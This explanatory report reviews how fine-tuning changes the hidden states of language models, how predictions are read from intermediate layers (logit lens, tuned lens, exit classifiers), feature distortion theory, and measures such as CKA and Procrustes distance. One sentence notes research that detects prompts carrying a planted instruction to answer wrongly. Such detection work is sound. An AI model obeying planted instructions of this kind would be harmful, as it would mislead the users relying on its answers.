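# How fine-tuning changes the early layers of language models, and what happens to predictions read from intermediate layers

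## Hidden states, fine-tuning and predictions read from the middle of a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Most are transformers, which process text through a few dozen layers in sequence, all with the same structure. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large general corpus. They, or others who download the model, may then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower dataset, such as product reviews labeled with the correct ratings. Fine-tuning usually optimizes only the prediction from the final layer. Predictions can also be read from a middle layer, and these may get better, get worse or stay the same when fine-tuning improves the final prediction.

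### The running sum

For every token in the text the model holds a vector of numbers, the hidden state. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, worked with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers in which this vector has 1,536 entries. A layer does not overwrite the vector. It computes an update and adds it:

h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, and f_l stands for everything layer l computes. (The update also depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens, through the attention operation; the formula leaves that out.) Applying the rule from layer l up to the last layer, L, gives

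h_L = h_l + f_{l+1}(h_l) + f_{l+2}(h_{l+1}) + … + f_L(h_{L-1})

so a hidden state in the middle is the final one minus the updates still to come. On a fixed text, influence runs only upward. A changed weight in layer 3 alters h_3, and through it the input to every later update; a changed weight in the last layer alters h_L and nothing below it.

The output head turns h_L into a prediction. It rescales the vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U to get one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to give probabilities that sum to one. Early, middle and late layers are roughly the first, middle and last third of the stack.

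### What fine-tuning is free to change

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and can adjust all of them, in every layer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on labelled answers.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adjusts far fewer numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each pretrained weight matrix W_0 fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W_0 + BA

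If W_0 has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r much smaller than both d and k. For a square matrix of side 4,096 and r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model initially computes exactly what it did before fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention weights, though in principle the method applies to any weight matrix.

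The hidden states can change even though the weights W_0 are fixed. The layer multiplies its input by W_0 + BA, so once BA is nonzero, the update f_l changes, and so can every hidden state from that layer up.

Training only a classifier leaves the model's hidden states for a given text unchanged. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts a small separate network that takes a hidden state as input. This makes classifier-only training the natural baseline for any claim about fine-tuning, since it measures what a classifier can already predict from the pretrained hidden states.

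### Turning a hidden state into a prediction

Whatever turns a hidden state into a prediction is a readout. The cheapest readout is the model's own output head, applied to h_l as if layer l were the last. This is the logit lens:

LogitLens(h_l) = softmax(Norm(h_l) W_U)

The logit lens sets all the remaining updates in the sum above to zero. It needs no training, and on the older model GPT-2 its guesses approach the final answer layer by layer. It fails on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top guess was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. They suggest two causes. The later layers' updates may be far from zero on average, and the lens leaves them out. Different layers may also represent the same feature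 along different directions, so a head fitted to the last layer decodes earlier vectors incorrectly.

Their remedy is the tuned lens, which translates the vector before passing it to the head:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

A_l is a square matrix and b_l a vector, one pair per layer. With A_l equal to the identity and b_l to zero, the formula is the logit lens again. Training leaves the language model fixed and adjusts only A_l and b_l, so as to minimise

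E[ KL( p_final ‖ TunedLens_l(h_l) ) ]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and p_final is the model's own final distribution. No labels enter. The tuned lens learns to predict what the model will predict, right or wrong.

The main criticism of the lens also stems from that target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, warns that the translation may produce guesses that resemble the final output and obscure the steps in between, and that a decodable prediction need not play any causal part in the model's answer. An experiment by Belrose and colleagues partly addresses this. In a model of 410 million parameters, they erased directions from the hidden state at layer 18, one at a time, and found that the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model's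 output (a rank correlation of 0.89). So the lens and the model rely on similar features, but this does not show that the model has already formed a prediction at layer 18.

An exit classifier drops the model's head altogether. Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues (2020), in *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?*, write it as

y_l = c_l(h_l)

with a separate small network c_l at each chosen layer. Training can fit these networks together with the model, or afterwards on a fixed one. Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference*, who found that fine-tuning lowered accuracy in early layers, attached one to every layer of several models: a network with 256 hidden units that outputs a probability for each class of review. Because such a classifier learns from labels, it can pick up information that is present at layer l and that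 the model never uses for its own answer.

### Early exit, and who wants intermediate predictions

Early exit means stopping at an intermediate layer and using its prediction. At layer l, the readout gives a probability distribution over tokens. If the highest probability, used as the measure of confidence, exceeds a threshold such as 0.85, the system emits that token and skips the remaining layers; otherwise it runs them. Hůla and colleagues instead measure confidence by the gap between the two highest probabilities, and add up these gaps over layers and sentences until one class passes the threshold.

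The main reason people want to emit tokens from an intermediate layer is to save compute during inference, and the amount saved depends heavily on the text. Kaplan placed a readout with the same form as the tuned lens at layer 14 of 28 and chose thresholds so that 90 percent of the tokens emitted early were among the full model's most probable choices. The system could then emit 96 percent of tokens early on arithmetic word problems, but only 8 percent on explanations in Chinese.

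Researchers also use intermediate predictions to study how a model reaches its answer. Belrose and colleagues tracked how the predictions of a 12-billion-parameter model changed from layer to layer, and used these changes to detect prompts containing a planted instruction to answer wrongly. Detection was perfect or near-perfect on five of nine tasks. They also gave three models worked examples with wrong answers, and found that accuracy peaked partway through the layers and fell to chance by the final one. Scardapane and colleagues use the term over-thinking for the general pattern in which later layers turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

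### Moved, lost, misread or never readable

Suppose someone fine-tunes a 32-layer model and the prediction read from layer 8 is poor. Fine-tuning may have shifted the hidden state or removed information from it. The information may still be there, but in a form the readout no longer fits. Or the prediction may not have been readable at layer 8 even before fine-tuning. Several of these can be true at once, and you cannot tell which from a single score at layer 8.

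| Case | What to compare | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The state moved | Hidden states for the same text, before and after | They differ |
| The readout no longer fits | Old readout and refitted readout, both on the new states | The refitted one scores higher |
| Information was lost | A readout fitted before, on the old states, and one refitted after, on the new | The score after is lower |
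| Never readable there | Fitted readouts on the old states, at this layer and at deeper ones | Poor here already, good deeper |

The distance hidden states move is the easiest of these to measure, but the least informative. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) changed a model's prompt and left its weights fixed. Padding of the same length as a useful prompt also moved the hidden states. It made classifiers fitted on the old states work less well on the new ones, and task performance fell. Distance from the starting point therefore did not track whether a prompt helped. The experiment concerned prompts, but the same caution applies to fine-tuning, where a large movement could accompany a prediction that improved, worsened or stayed the same.

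Loss and misfit add up exactly. Write S(R, h) for the score of readout R on hidden states h, with R and h from before fine-tuning and R′ and h′ the refitted readout and the states from after. Then

S(R, h) − S(R, h′) = [S(R, h) − S(R′, h′)] + [S(R′, h′) − S(R, h′)]

The left side is the drop measured with the old readout. The first bracket is information lost, and *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines forgetting this way, with linear classifiers as readouts. The second bracket is readout mismatch. In a made-up example, accuracy falls from 80 to 55 percent with the old readout and recovers to 76 percent with a new one. Of the 25 percentage points lost, 4 are due to lost information and 21 to mismatch.

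In real networks, the mismatch between old readouts and new states can account for more of the lost accuracy than lost information does. In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) trained a small image network on ten tasks in turn and then retested it on the earlier ones. The old readouts failed quickly, while refitted ones lost much less accuracy. Rotating, shifting and uniformly rescaling the new states to match the old ones closed about half of the gap between the old and refitted readouts, so roughly half of the mismatch was a change of coordinates. In *Lost or Hidden?*, also with images, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) found that a linear map from new states to old restored many features that had seemed deleted. With most of the training methods they tried, the map restored less as the number of tasks grew. Both studies used networks much smaller than a language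 model, so they provide stronger evidence for the method than for what to expect at layer 8 of a 32-layer language model.

A model may not use the information that a refitted readout recovers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of several language models to distinguish true statements from false ones, including negated statements. The classifiers were almost perfect in every model, but the answers of several pretrained models did not reflect the distinction.

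The case of a prediction that was never readable needs readouts of different strength. Kaplan tried a series of them at layer 12 of a 24-layer model and counted how often the top token fell within the full model's 90 percent most probable set:

| Readout at layer 12 of 24 | Acceptable tokens |
|---|---|
| Output head applied directly | 0.3–1.4% |
| Rotation, then head | 5–10% |
| Rotation and one scale factor, then head | 35–47% |
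| Full matrix and offset, then head | 61–78% |

The rise from about 1 percent to 61 or more comes entirely from correcting the mismatch, since the hidden state is the same and only its translation has improved. Adding a small neural network to the matrix raised the average only from 63.8 to 64.5 percent, and Kaplan concludes that the remaining gap reflects a limit on the information available at that depth. That is probably mostly right, but the larger readout reached 95 percent on its training data, a sign of memorisation, so it might have done better with more data.

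Whether information is "available" in a hidden state depends on what the readout can compute. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what the reader is able to compute, and under this definition further computation can create usable information. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that if a readout can compute any function, two representations are equally useful to it whenever a reversible map connects them. "Lost" and "never readable" therefore always mean lost or unreadable to a particular kind of readout, such as a linear one. A prediction may also be unreadable at one token because the relevant information is still at an earlier token, and attention moves it only in a later layer.

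The way predictions are read from intermediate layers can affect a study's results. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, report that newer models tend to be less suited to early exit. In a test on exam questions that held the loss of accuracy to about 5 percent, Llama2-7B could skip 4.69 percent of its layers and the newer Llama3-8B only 0.18 percent. But the researchers applied each model's own output head directly to the intermediate layers, so some of the decline may come from a mismatch between the head and those layers that a fitted translation would remove.

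### Accuracy and agreement

An intermediate prediction can be scored by accuracy, which compares it with the correct label, or by agreement, which compares it with the model's own final prediction, for example by counting matching top choices or measuring KL divergence. Early-exit work relies on agreement because it needs no labels, but agreement can mislead badly. Kaplan tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 60 arithmetic problems with early exit at half depth. The full model solved all 60, while the early-exit version with a loose threshold solved 12. Yet 87.4 percent of its early-exit tokens on this kind of text counted as acceptable by the full model's standard, the highest rate among seven kinds of text. Answers were about 200 tokens long, and perhaps five of those tokens carried the result.

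Fine-tuning can also change the final prediction, so an intermediate prediction can move further from it without changing itself. Suppose a model labels reviews "good" or "bad" and, for simplicity, its head uses the two entries of the hidden state directly as the logits for those labels. For one negative review, the state just before the last layer is (2, 1), which gives an intermediate prediction of "good" with probability 0.73. The last layer adds (1, 0), so the final state is (3, 1) and the final prediction is "good" with probability 0.88. Both predictions are wrong. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, so that it adds (−1, 2) instead, the final state becomes (1, 3) and the final prediction becomes "bad" with probability 0.88. The intermediate prediction is still "good" with probability 0.73, because the hidden state and the readout haven't changed, but the KL divergence between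 the final and intermediate predictions has risen from 0.07 to 0.83.

For example, a model's intermediate and final predictions on 100 reviews might be identical before fine-tuning, with 70 correct. If fine-tuning then corrects 20 of the final layer's errors, the final layer gets 90 right. Agreement between the two sets of predictions falls from 100 to 80 percent, while the accuracy of the intermediate predictions stays at 70 percent. Refitting a tuned lens could raise agreement again even though the hidden state it reads has not changed, because the lens is trained to match the new final output. An exit classifier trained on labels avoids this problem because fine-tuning the model does not change the labels.

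## Theory: what a loss at the last layer does to the layers below it

Fine-tuning with a final-only loss, one computed from the last layer's output alone, still changes the early layers. Gradient descent adjusts every weight according to its effect on the loss, and an early weight affects the loss through all the layers above it.

### The gradient that reaches layer l

Write ℒ for the loss on one text, and g_l for its gradient with respect to the hidden state h_l, the direction in which a small change to h_l would raise the loss fastest. Layer j adds f_j(h_{j-1}) to its input. Its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, is therefore I + F_j, where I is the identity matrix and F_j holds the derivatives of f_j. The chain rule gives

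g_l = (I + F_{l+1})ᵀ (I + F_{l+2})ᵀ … (I + F_L)ᵀ g_L

so the gradient at layer l is the final gradient multiplied by the Jacobians of all the later layers. (Because of attention, h_l strictly stands here for the states of all tokens, stacked into one long vector.) The gradient for the weights of layer l follows from g_l by one more application of the chain rule.

Multiplying out the brackets gives g_L plus terms that each contain at least one F_j. The g_L term reaches every layer unchanged. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) pointed this out for the image networks that introduced the additive design, and concluded that a layer's gradient does not vanish even when the weights are arbitrarily small.

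Now suppose a readout at layer l gives an intermediate prediction with a loss ℒ_l of its own. That loss appears nowhere in the formula, so no term rewards a prediction that is readable at layer l. If training moves the hidden state a small distance η against g_l, the intermediate loss changes by about

−η (g_l · ∇ℒ_l)

where ∇ℒ_l is the gradient of ℒ_l with respect to h_l. The intermediate prediction improves if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and gets worse if they oppose each other. If they are perpendicular, a small step does nothing to it. Two directions picked at random in a space of 1,536 dimensions have a cosine of only about 0.03 in size, so a task that had nothing to do with the intermediate prediction would disturb it slowly. The two gradients in a real model are probably not unrelated, since both concern the same text and often the same label.

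### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, an early readout scores the hidden state h = (1, 0) with the head v = (1, 0), which gives 1. The rest of the network amounts to scoring h with u = (−1, 2), which gives a final score of −1. Higher is better for both scores.

Training on the final score alone moves h along u. A step of size 0.5 gives h = (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−1, 2) = (0.5, 1), which raises the final score from −1 to 1.5 and lowers the early score from 1 to 0.5. A refitted head (0, 1) would give 1 on the new state, so the drop is readout mismatch. The early score is still positive, so the prediction is still correct and accuracy would not change yet. After two more such steps, h is (−0.5, 3). The old head now gives −0.5, which is wrong, while the refitted head gives 3.

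Suppose now that training also includes an intermediate loss, computed from the early score, with relative weight k. The step goes along u + kv:

h = (0.5 + 0.5k, 1)

early score = 0.5 + 0.5k

final score = 1.5 − 0.5k

With k = 1, the early score stays at 1 and the final score reaches 1 instead of 1.5, so the final score gains 2 instead of 2.5, or one fifth less. In general, holding the early score fixed reduces the final gain by a fraction equal to the squared cosine of the angle between u and v, here (−1/√5)² = 0.2. If u and v were perpendicular, the final gain would not shrink, and with u = (1, 2) the original step would have raised both scores.

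The example simplifies training in several ways. Training changes hidden states only through the weights, which all texts and tokens share, so a step that suits one text may harm another. Real losses flatten as a prediction becomes confident, which shrinks the later steps. The example also freezes everything above the early layer, but in practice the later layers train too. They might learn to score the state (1, 1) with (1, 2) instead of (−1, 2), which would raise the final score from 1 to 3. The setback of 0.5 therefore comes from a single step and may not last through a whole training run. Finally, the example has only one input, for which some refitted head always works. Testing whether information has survived requires one head to serve many inputs.

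### Feature distortion and training the head first

People who turn a language model into a classifier often discard its output head and attach an untrained one. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied what this does to the layer below, using about the simplest network that has one:

prediction = a · (Mx)

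The matrix M turns an input x of d numbers into q features, and the head a weights them, with no nonlinearity. Pretraining supplies a starting matrix M_0 within distance ε of an ideal matrix M_*, for which some head a_* gives the right answer on every input. The training inputs span only m of the d dimensions, with m smaller than d − q, and the test inputs also vary in the remaining dimensions. Training minimises squared error in infinitesimally small steps.

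With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets in a vector Y, the gradient for the feature matrix is

2a (XMᵀa − Y)ᵀ X

For any direction z perpendicular to all the training inputs, Xz = 0, so the gradient has no effect on Mz and the features in that direction never change. Features therefore change along some directions but not others, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion. The head adapts to the changed features but is also applied to the unchanged ones.

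A made-up example shows the damage. Suppose a model has one feature, M = (1, 1), and the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the pretrained feature is perfect and the ideal head is a = 2. All training inputs lie on the first axis, and the head starts at 0. Small gradient steps keep a² − M₁² at its initial value of −1, and training stops when aM₁ = 2, at a ≈ 1.25 and M₁ ≈ 1.60, with M₂ still at 1. The model now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is exact on the training data but more than a third too low along the second axis. A new head cannot fix this, because it can only rescale (1.60, 1), and the correct answer weights both inputs equally. Unlike in the earlier example, the information is lost, at least to a linear readout. If the head had been trained alone first, it would have reached 2 and the error would have been zero, so further training would not have changed the feature.

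The general theorem bounds the error on the shifted test inputs from below:

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ / √q) · min(φ, φ²/‖w_*‖) / (1 + ‖w_*‖)² − ε ]

Σ describes how the test inputs vary, and σ_min(Σ) is its smallest singular value. The angle θ is the largest principal angle between the directions the pretrained features respond to and the directions missing from the training data; the theorem requires cos θ > 0. The vector w_* is the true map from input to answer. The most important term is φ² = |(a_0 · a_*)² − (a_* · a_*)²|, which measures the misalignment between the starting head a_0 and the ideal head a_*. Greater misalignment raises the bound. If the error ε in the pretrained features is large, the bound becomes trivial, so it is informative only when the features are good. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not help.

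Kumar and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with training the head alone. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the error of head-only training on shifted inputs becomes negligible next to that of fine-tuning. On inputs like the training data the order reverses: if the features are imperfect, fine-tuning almost surely does better, because it can correct them. The remedy they propose is to train the head first and then all the weights together. Their proof that this avoids distortion covers only perfect features, a case in which head-only training would have been enough. The stronger evidence for it comes from experiments on image classifiers:

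| Training method | Average accuracy, familiar kind of image | Average accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| All weights at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The researchers also measured how far the features moved on one of the datasets. Full fine-tuning moved them by 0.0188 on average for familiar images and by 0.0167 for shifted ones. The theory correctly predicts that features move more for familiar images, but it also predicts no movement in the unseen directions, and the features of shifted images moved almost as far. So the linear model probably captures only part of what happens in a deep network. Training the head first reduced both movements nearly twentyfold. With a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning was more accurate than head-only training on shifted images as well (71 percent versus 66 percent),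 as the condition on feature quality would suggest.

For language models, the theorem matters most when the head is new. When a model is fine-tuned through its own output head, as in instruction tuning, pretraining has already fitted that head to the features, so the theorem gives much less reason to expect distortion.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to transformers and tested it on RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model, with 13 text-classification datasets. They approximate training as linear in the weights. Under that approximation the final features φ of a text x change by

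φ_after(x) − φ_before(x) = η Σ_i Θ(x, x_i) V_0ᵀ δ_i

where η is the learning rate, V_0 the starting head and δ_i the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities on training text i. The matrix Θ(x, x_i), the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a training step on text i moves the features of x. The product V_0ᵀδ_i is the final gradient g_L of the derivation above with its sign reversed. If the head is random, the first gradients that the lower layers receive point in largely random directions.

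Training the head first makes δ_i smaller, as Kumar and colleagues had argued, and Tomihari and Sato found that it also makes the head much larger. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the head's norm grew from 0.78 to 31. A head ten times larger moves the features ten times as far per step, but that movement changes the logits a hundred times as much, so the model can reach the same logits with about a tenth of the feature movement. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head directly, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. The same roughly held for LoRA, where training the head first cut the movement on RTE from 10.6 to 4.6. Their approximation covers one epoch of training and their measurements concern the features just below the head, so we can infer little from them about layer 3 or 4 of the 12.

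Head-first training may also only postpone the damage. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a task that needs features the pretrained network already has and one it lacks. When the head is trained first, it gives the old features the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one. Once full fine-tuning starts to learn the new feature, those weights must readjust, and the old features shift with them. In a simulation with 20 old features, head-first training ended with about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning. They measured distortion after refitting the output weights on the original task, so this too is lost information and not just the effect of outdated output weights.

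They also found that if the output layer trains much faster than the layer below, the network learns the new feature and leaves the old ones almost untouched. They proved this in the limit where the ratio of the two speeds goes to infinity, assuming that the unused part of the network starts out very small. In the simulation, all the methods that trained the lower layer reached almost zero training loss, whether or not they distorted the old features. Minimizing a loss applied only at the last layer therefore did not require the distortion. The starting point and the relative speeds of the layers determined which solution training reached. Anguita (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, similarly finds that in a simplified linear network, a smaller initial scale in the earlier layers lets fine-tuning both reuse old features and refine them.

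### Why early predictions might improve anyway

The additive design, known as residual connections, pulls the other way. Let ℒ(h) be the loss that results from applying the output head directly to a state h. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, expanded the final loss around earlier states. In the notation used here,

ℒ(h_L) ≈ ℒ(h_l) + Σ_{j=l+1}^{L} f_j(h_{j-1}) · ∇ℒ(h_{j-1})

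The first term on the right is the loss of the logit lens at layer l, and the others are the corrections that later layers make. The training objective depends only on their sum, so training can lower it by improving the early prediction, improving the corrections, or worsening one to improve the other by more.

The approximation holds only when the updates are small. In image networks, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the updates tended to point in a direction that reduces the loss, most clearly in the later layers, where they were also small. But in two of their four architectures, the first few layers changed the hidden state by up to twice its own length, and removing the first layer ruined the predictions. So although the argument is good for late layers, it is weak for the early layers this report is about.

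Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, take the idea further for transformers. They assume that training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, leads the layers to carry hidden states along a shortest path from input to output (a geodesic in the space of distributions). For any three layers l₁ < l₂ < l₃ they then prove that

cos(h_{l₁}, h_{l₃}) < cos(h_{l₂}, h_{l₃})

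so a state resembles the final one more closely the deeper it lies. A second theorem, in the conference version, *Tracing Representation Progression* (2025), concerns predictions. It adds the assumption of neural collapse, a pattern seen late in the training of classifiers: the final states of all examples in a class nearly coincide, the classes lie as far apart as possible, and the head's weights line up with the class averages. Under both assumptions, the probability that the output head assigns to the correct class rises with every layer. Jiang and colleagues use this to explain saturation events, in which the model's final top choice already comes first at some earlier layer and stays there.

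The explanation has gaps. With three or more classes, the top class can gain probability and still lose first place, for example by going from 0.40 to 0.42 while a rival goes from 0.35 to 0.50. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not follow the shortest path exactly, so some examples break the pattern. Neural collapse also poorly describes a model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens after a short fine-tuning run. And a probability that rises steadily through the layers can still start very low. In Jiang and colleagues' own image transformer trained on a large dataset, states from distant layers were almost orthogonal. When they let the model exit early at a fixed level of confidence, most images still went through to the last layer.

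The theory fits measurements on language models less well than those on image models. Jiang and colleagues conclude from image transformers that there is little or no rotation between layers, but the logit lens fails on BLOOM, and Kaplan needed a full matrix to make hidden states halfway through the model readable. Over-thinking, where later layers spoil a correct prediction, also contradicts the idea that predictions improve steadily from layer to layer. The residual argument makes it plausible that fine-tuning helps predictions in the late layers and perhaps some in the middle, but it doesn't show that a loss at the last layer alone is enough for early ones. Jiang and colleagues added losses at every layer to improve those.

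### When early layers should change

Some tasks require changes in the early layers, though such changes have so far looked like a side effect. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one block of an image network at a time and froze the rest. The best block to train depended on how the new data differed from the old. For blurred or otherwise corrupted images, training the first block worked best, with 82.8 percent accuracy against 79.9 percent for training the whole network. With permuted labels, training the last layer worked best, with 93.8 percent against 85.9 percent. Middle blocks did best when the classes stayed the same but contained new subtypes, such as different vegetables.

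Suppose that corruption multiplies every input to a two-layer network by an invertible matrix A but leaves the correct answers unchanged. If the first layer originally multiplied its input by B, it can switch to BA⁻¹, so that the corrupted input Ax produces the same hidden state that the clean input x used to produce. Training only the last layer may fail, because the frozen first layer can ignore directions in the corrupted input that the answer depends on. If instead the inputs stay the same and every answer is multiplied by a constant, training the last layer can correct for the change, but training only the first layer may not.

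Lee and colleagues did not look at intermediate predictions, but the first case implies that a loss at the last layer alone can repair them. Once the first layer has undone the corruption, every hidden state above it returns to what it was on clean inputs, so every old readout works again.

They also prove that training only the first layer can beat full fine-tuning when data are scarce. Their explanation is similar to that of Kumar and colleagues. Full fine-tuning also changes the head, which then no longer fits features in directions that the small dataset did not cover. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and in the experiments on corrupted images the advantage shrank as the training set grew.

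Some evidence suggests that early layers are worth changing in language models too. *DiaBlo* (2025) trained eight neighbouring layers of the 32-layer Llama3-8B at a time and tested the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Accuracy was 60.67 percent when training layers 0–7, 58.92 percent for layers 8–15, 40.47 percent for layers 16–23 and 31.63 percent for layers 24–31. Changing an early layer also alters the input to every layer above it, so the early layers had more influence on the output, and the result does not show that they held the wrong features for arithmetic.

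Fine-tuning all the layers together may not change the early layers much. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found little weight change in the early layers of a 13-billion-parameter model and attributes this to gradients that weaken on the way down. The derivation allows such weakening but doesn't require it, because g_L also reaches the lower layers directly. Adam, a common optimiser, also divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily produce a small step.

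### Predictions that experiments can test

- **Gradient angle.** The angle between the final and intermediate gradients at layer l, measured before fine-tuning, should predict whether the intermediate prediction gets better or worse. The derivation covers one small step, so the forecast should be best early in training.
- **New heads.** Fine-tuning through a new, untrained head should disturb the lower layers more than fine-tuning the same model on the same data through its own head. Training the new head first should reduce the difference, though perhaps only for a while. If all three versions disturb the early layers equally, feature distortion is not the main cause.
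- **Refitted readouts.** If the worked example is the better guide, refitting the readout should recover most of the lost accuracy. If feature distortion is, a gap should remain, and it should be wider on texts unlike the fine-tuning data.
- **Kind of task.** Fine-tuning on garbled or misspelled text should change early layers and improve intermediate predictions there. Fine-tuning on familiar text with renamed labels should leave early states mostly alone, so that new readouts on the old states do as well as new readouts on the new ones.
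- **Depth.** The residual argument implies that accuracy read through the output head rises from layer to layer and that predictions settle. A peak before the last layer counts against it.
- **Gradient size.** If early layers move little only because their updates are small, equalising the relative size of the updates should remove the difference. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, ran this test and found that the difference disappeared in some models and persisted in others.
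- **Price of an intermediate loss.** Adding one should hold up the early prediction, at a final cost that depends on how strongly the two gradients conflict. If later layers can adapt, the cost should shrink with longer training. A cost that persists would suggest that the two predictions compete for room in the same hidden state.

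## How far each layer moves during fine-tuning

To measure how far fine-tuning moves a layer, researchers run the same texts through the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the hidden states. In nearly all such comparisons, the states near the output move most and those near the input move least. But researchers use different measures of distance, and some of the most striking figures depend on the measure.

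### Two measures of distance

Take one layer and n texts. Let X hold the hidden states from before fine-tuning, one row per text, and Y the states from after. (Most studies average each text's states over its tokens, or use a single special token.) Subtract each column's mean. Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This amounts to listing how similar each pair of texts is before and after, and taking the cosine between the two lists. A CKA of 1 means that the texts have kept their arrangement relative to one another, so studies often report 1 − CKA as the amount of change.

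For the Procrustes distance, first divide X and Y each by its own Frobenius norm. Then rotate Y until it fits X as closely as possible and measure what is left:

Δ_P = min over R of ‖X − YR‖, with RᵀR = I

Δ_P = √(2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*)

Here ‖·‖_* is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The distance runs from 0 to √2, or about 1.41.

Both measures are unaffected by adding the same vector to every state, rotating or reflecting all the states together, or rescaling them uniformly. Any of these changes could make an old readout fail, and in the image networks of Anthes and colleagues, they accounted for about half of the readout mismatch.

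CKA is also nearly insensitive to changes along directions in which the states vary little. Suppose the states have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and vary independently along another with a standard deviation of 1, and fine-tuning erases the second direction. Then 1 − CKA is only 0.00005, while the Procrustes distance is 0.10. If the correct label depended on the second direction, no readout could recover the label from the fine-tuned states. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows more generally that CKA depends on the square of the variance along the altered direction, while a close relative of the Procrustes distance depends on the variance itself.

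Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on BERT, an older language model mostly fine-tuned as a classifier. They deleted directions from its last layer, starting with those of least variance, until each measure exceeded its typical distance between two copies pretrained from different random seeds. The Procrustes distance exceeded this threshold when about 85 percent of the directions had been deleted and a linear sentiment classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80 to 70 percent (guessing gives 50). CKA exceeded it only at 97 percent, when accuracy had dropped to 63 percent.

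### First measurements on BERT and its relatives

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the 24-layer version of BERT on sentiment, paraphrase detection and inference between sentences. The attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, changed drastically in the last layers and little elsewhere. The hidden states also changed noticeably in the middle layers. They compared the hidden states using SVCCA, a correlation-based measure that is approximately unaffected by any reversible linear map, so it misses even more changes than CKA does.

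They then restored the pretrained weights in the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. Restoring any one of layers 0 to 10 hardly changed the final hidden states, which suggests that the changes in any single early layer were not necessary. But the other early layers stayed fine-tuned each time, so the test doesn't show what would happen if all eleven were restored together.

*Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang, Liu and Bowman, 2021) used CKA to compare the layers of models fine-tuned on twelve tasks. In almost every fine-tuned RoBERTa (12 layers) and ALBERT (24 layers), the layers formed an early block and a late block, with similar states within each. The states in the early block also resembled those of the pretrained model, but the top few layers of the late block matched no layer of the pretrained model. In ALBERT fine-tuned to judge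 whether one sentence follows from another, the early block covered about 10 layers and the late block about 14.

If the late layers all hold nearly the same state, the last few must contribute little. Phang and colleagues therefore fed intermediate states directly to the fine-tuned output head. With RoBERTa on Yelp reviews, dropping the top four layers lowered the score only from 96.1 to 95.5, without further training. A new head trained on the pretrained model's intermediate states did far worse than one trained on the fine-tuned model's. So fine-tuning with a loss only at the final layer greatly improved what a readout could find at layer 8 of 12, as the residual argument allows. Part of that gain may arise because they read only the classification token's state, and fine-tuning may have moved information there that the pretrained model held at other tokens.

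Unlike the other two models, ELECTRA had no clear blocks on most tasks, and dropping almost any number of its top layers ruined the predictions. Even with a retrained head, performance fell quickly once one or two layers were removed. Phang and colleagues suspect that ELECTRA's different pretraining task is the reason, but did not test this.

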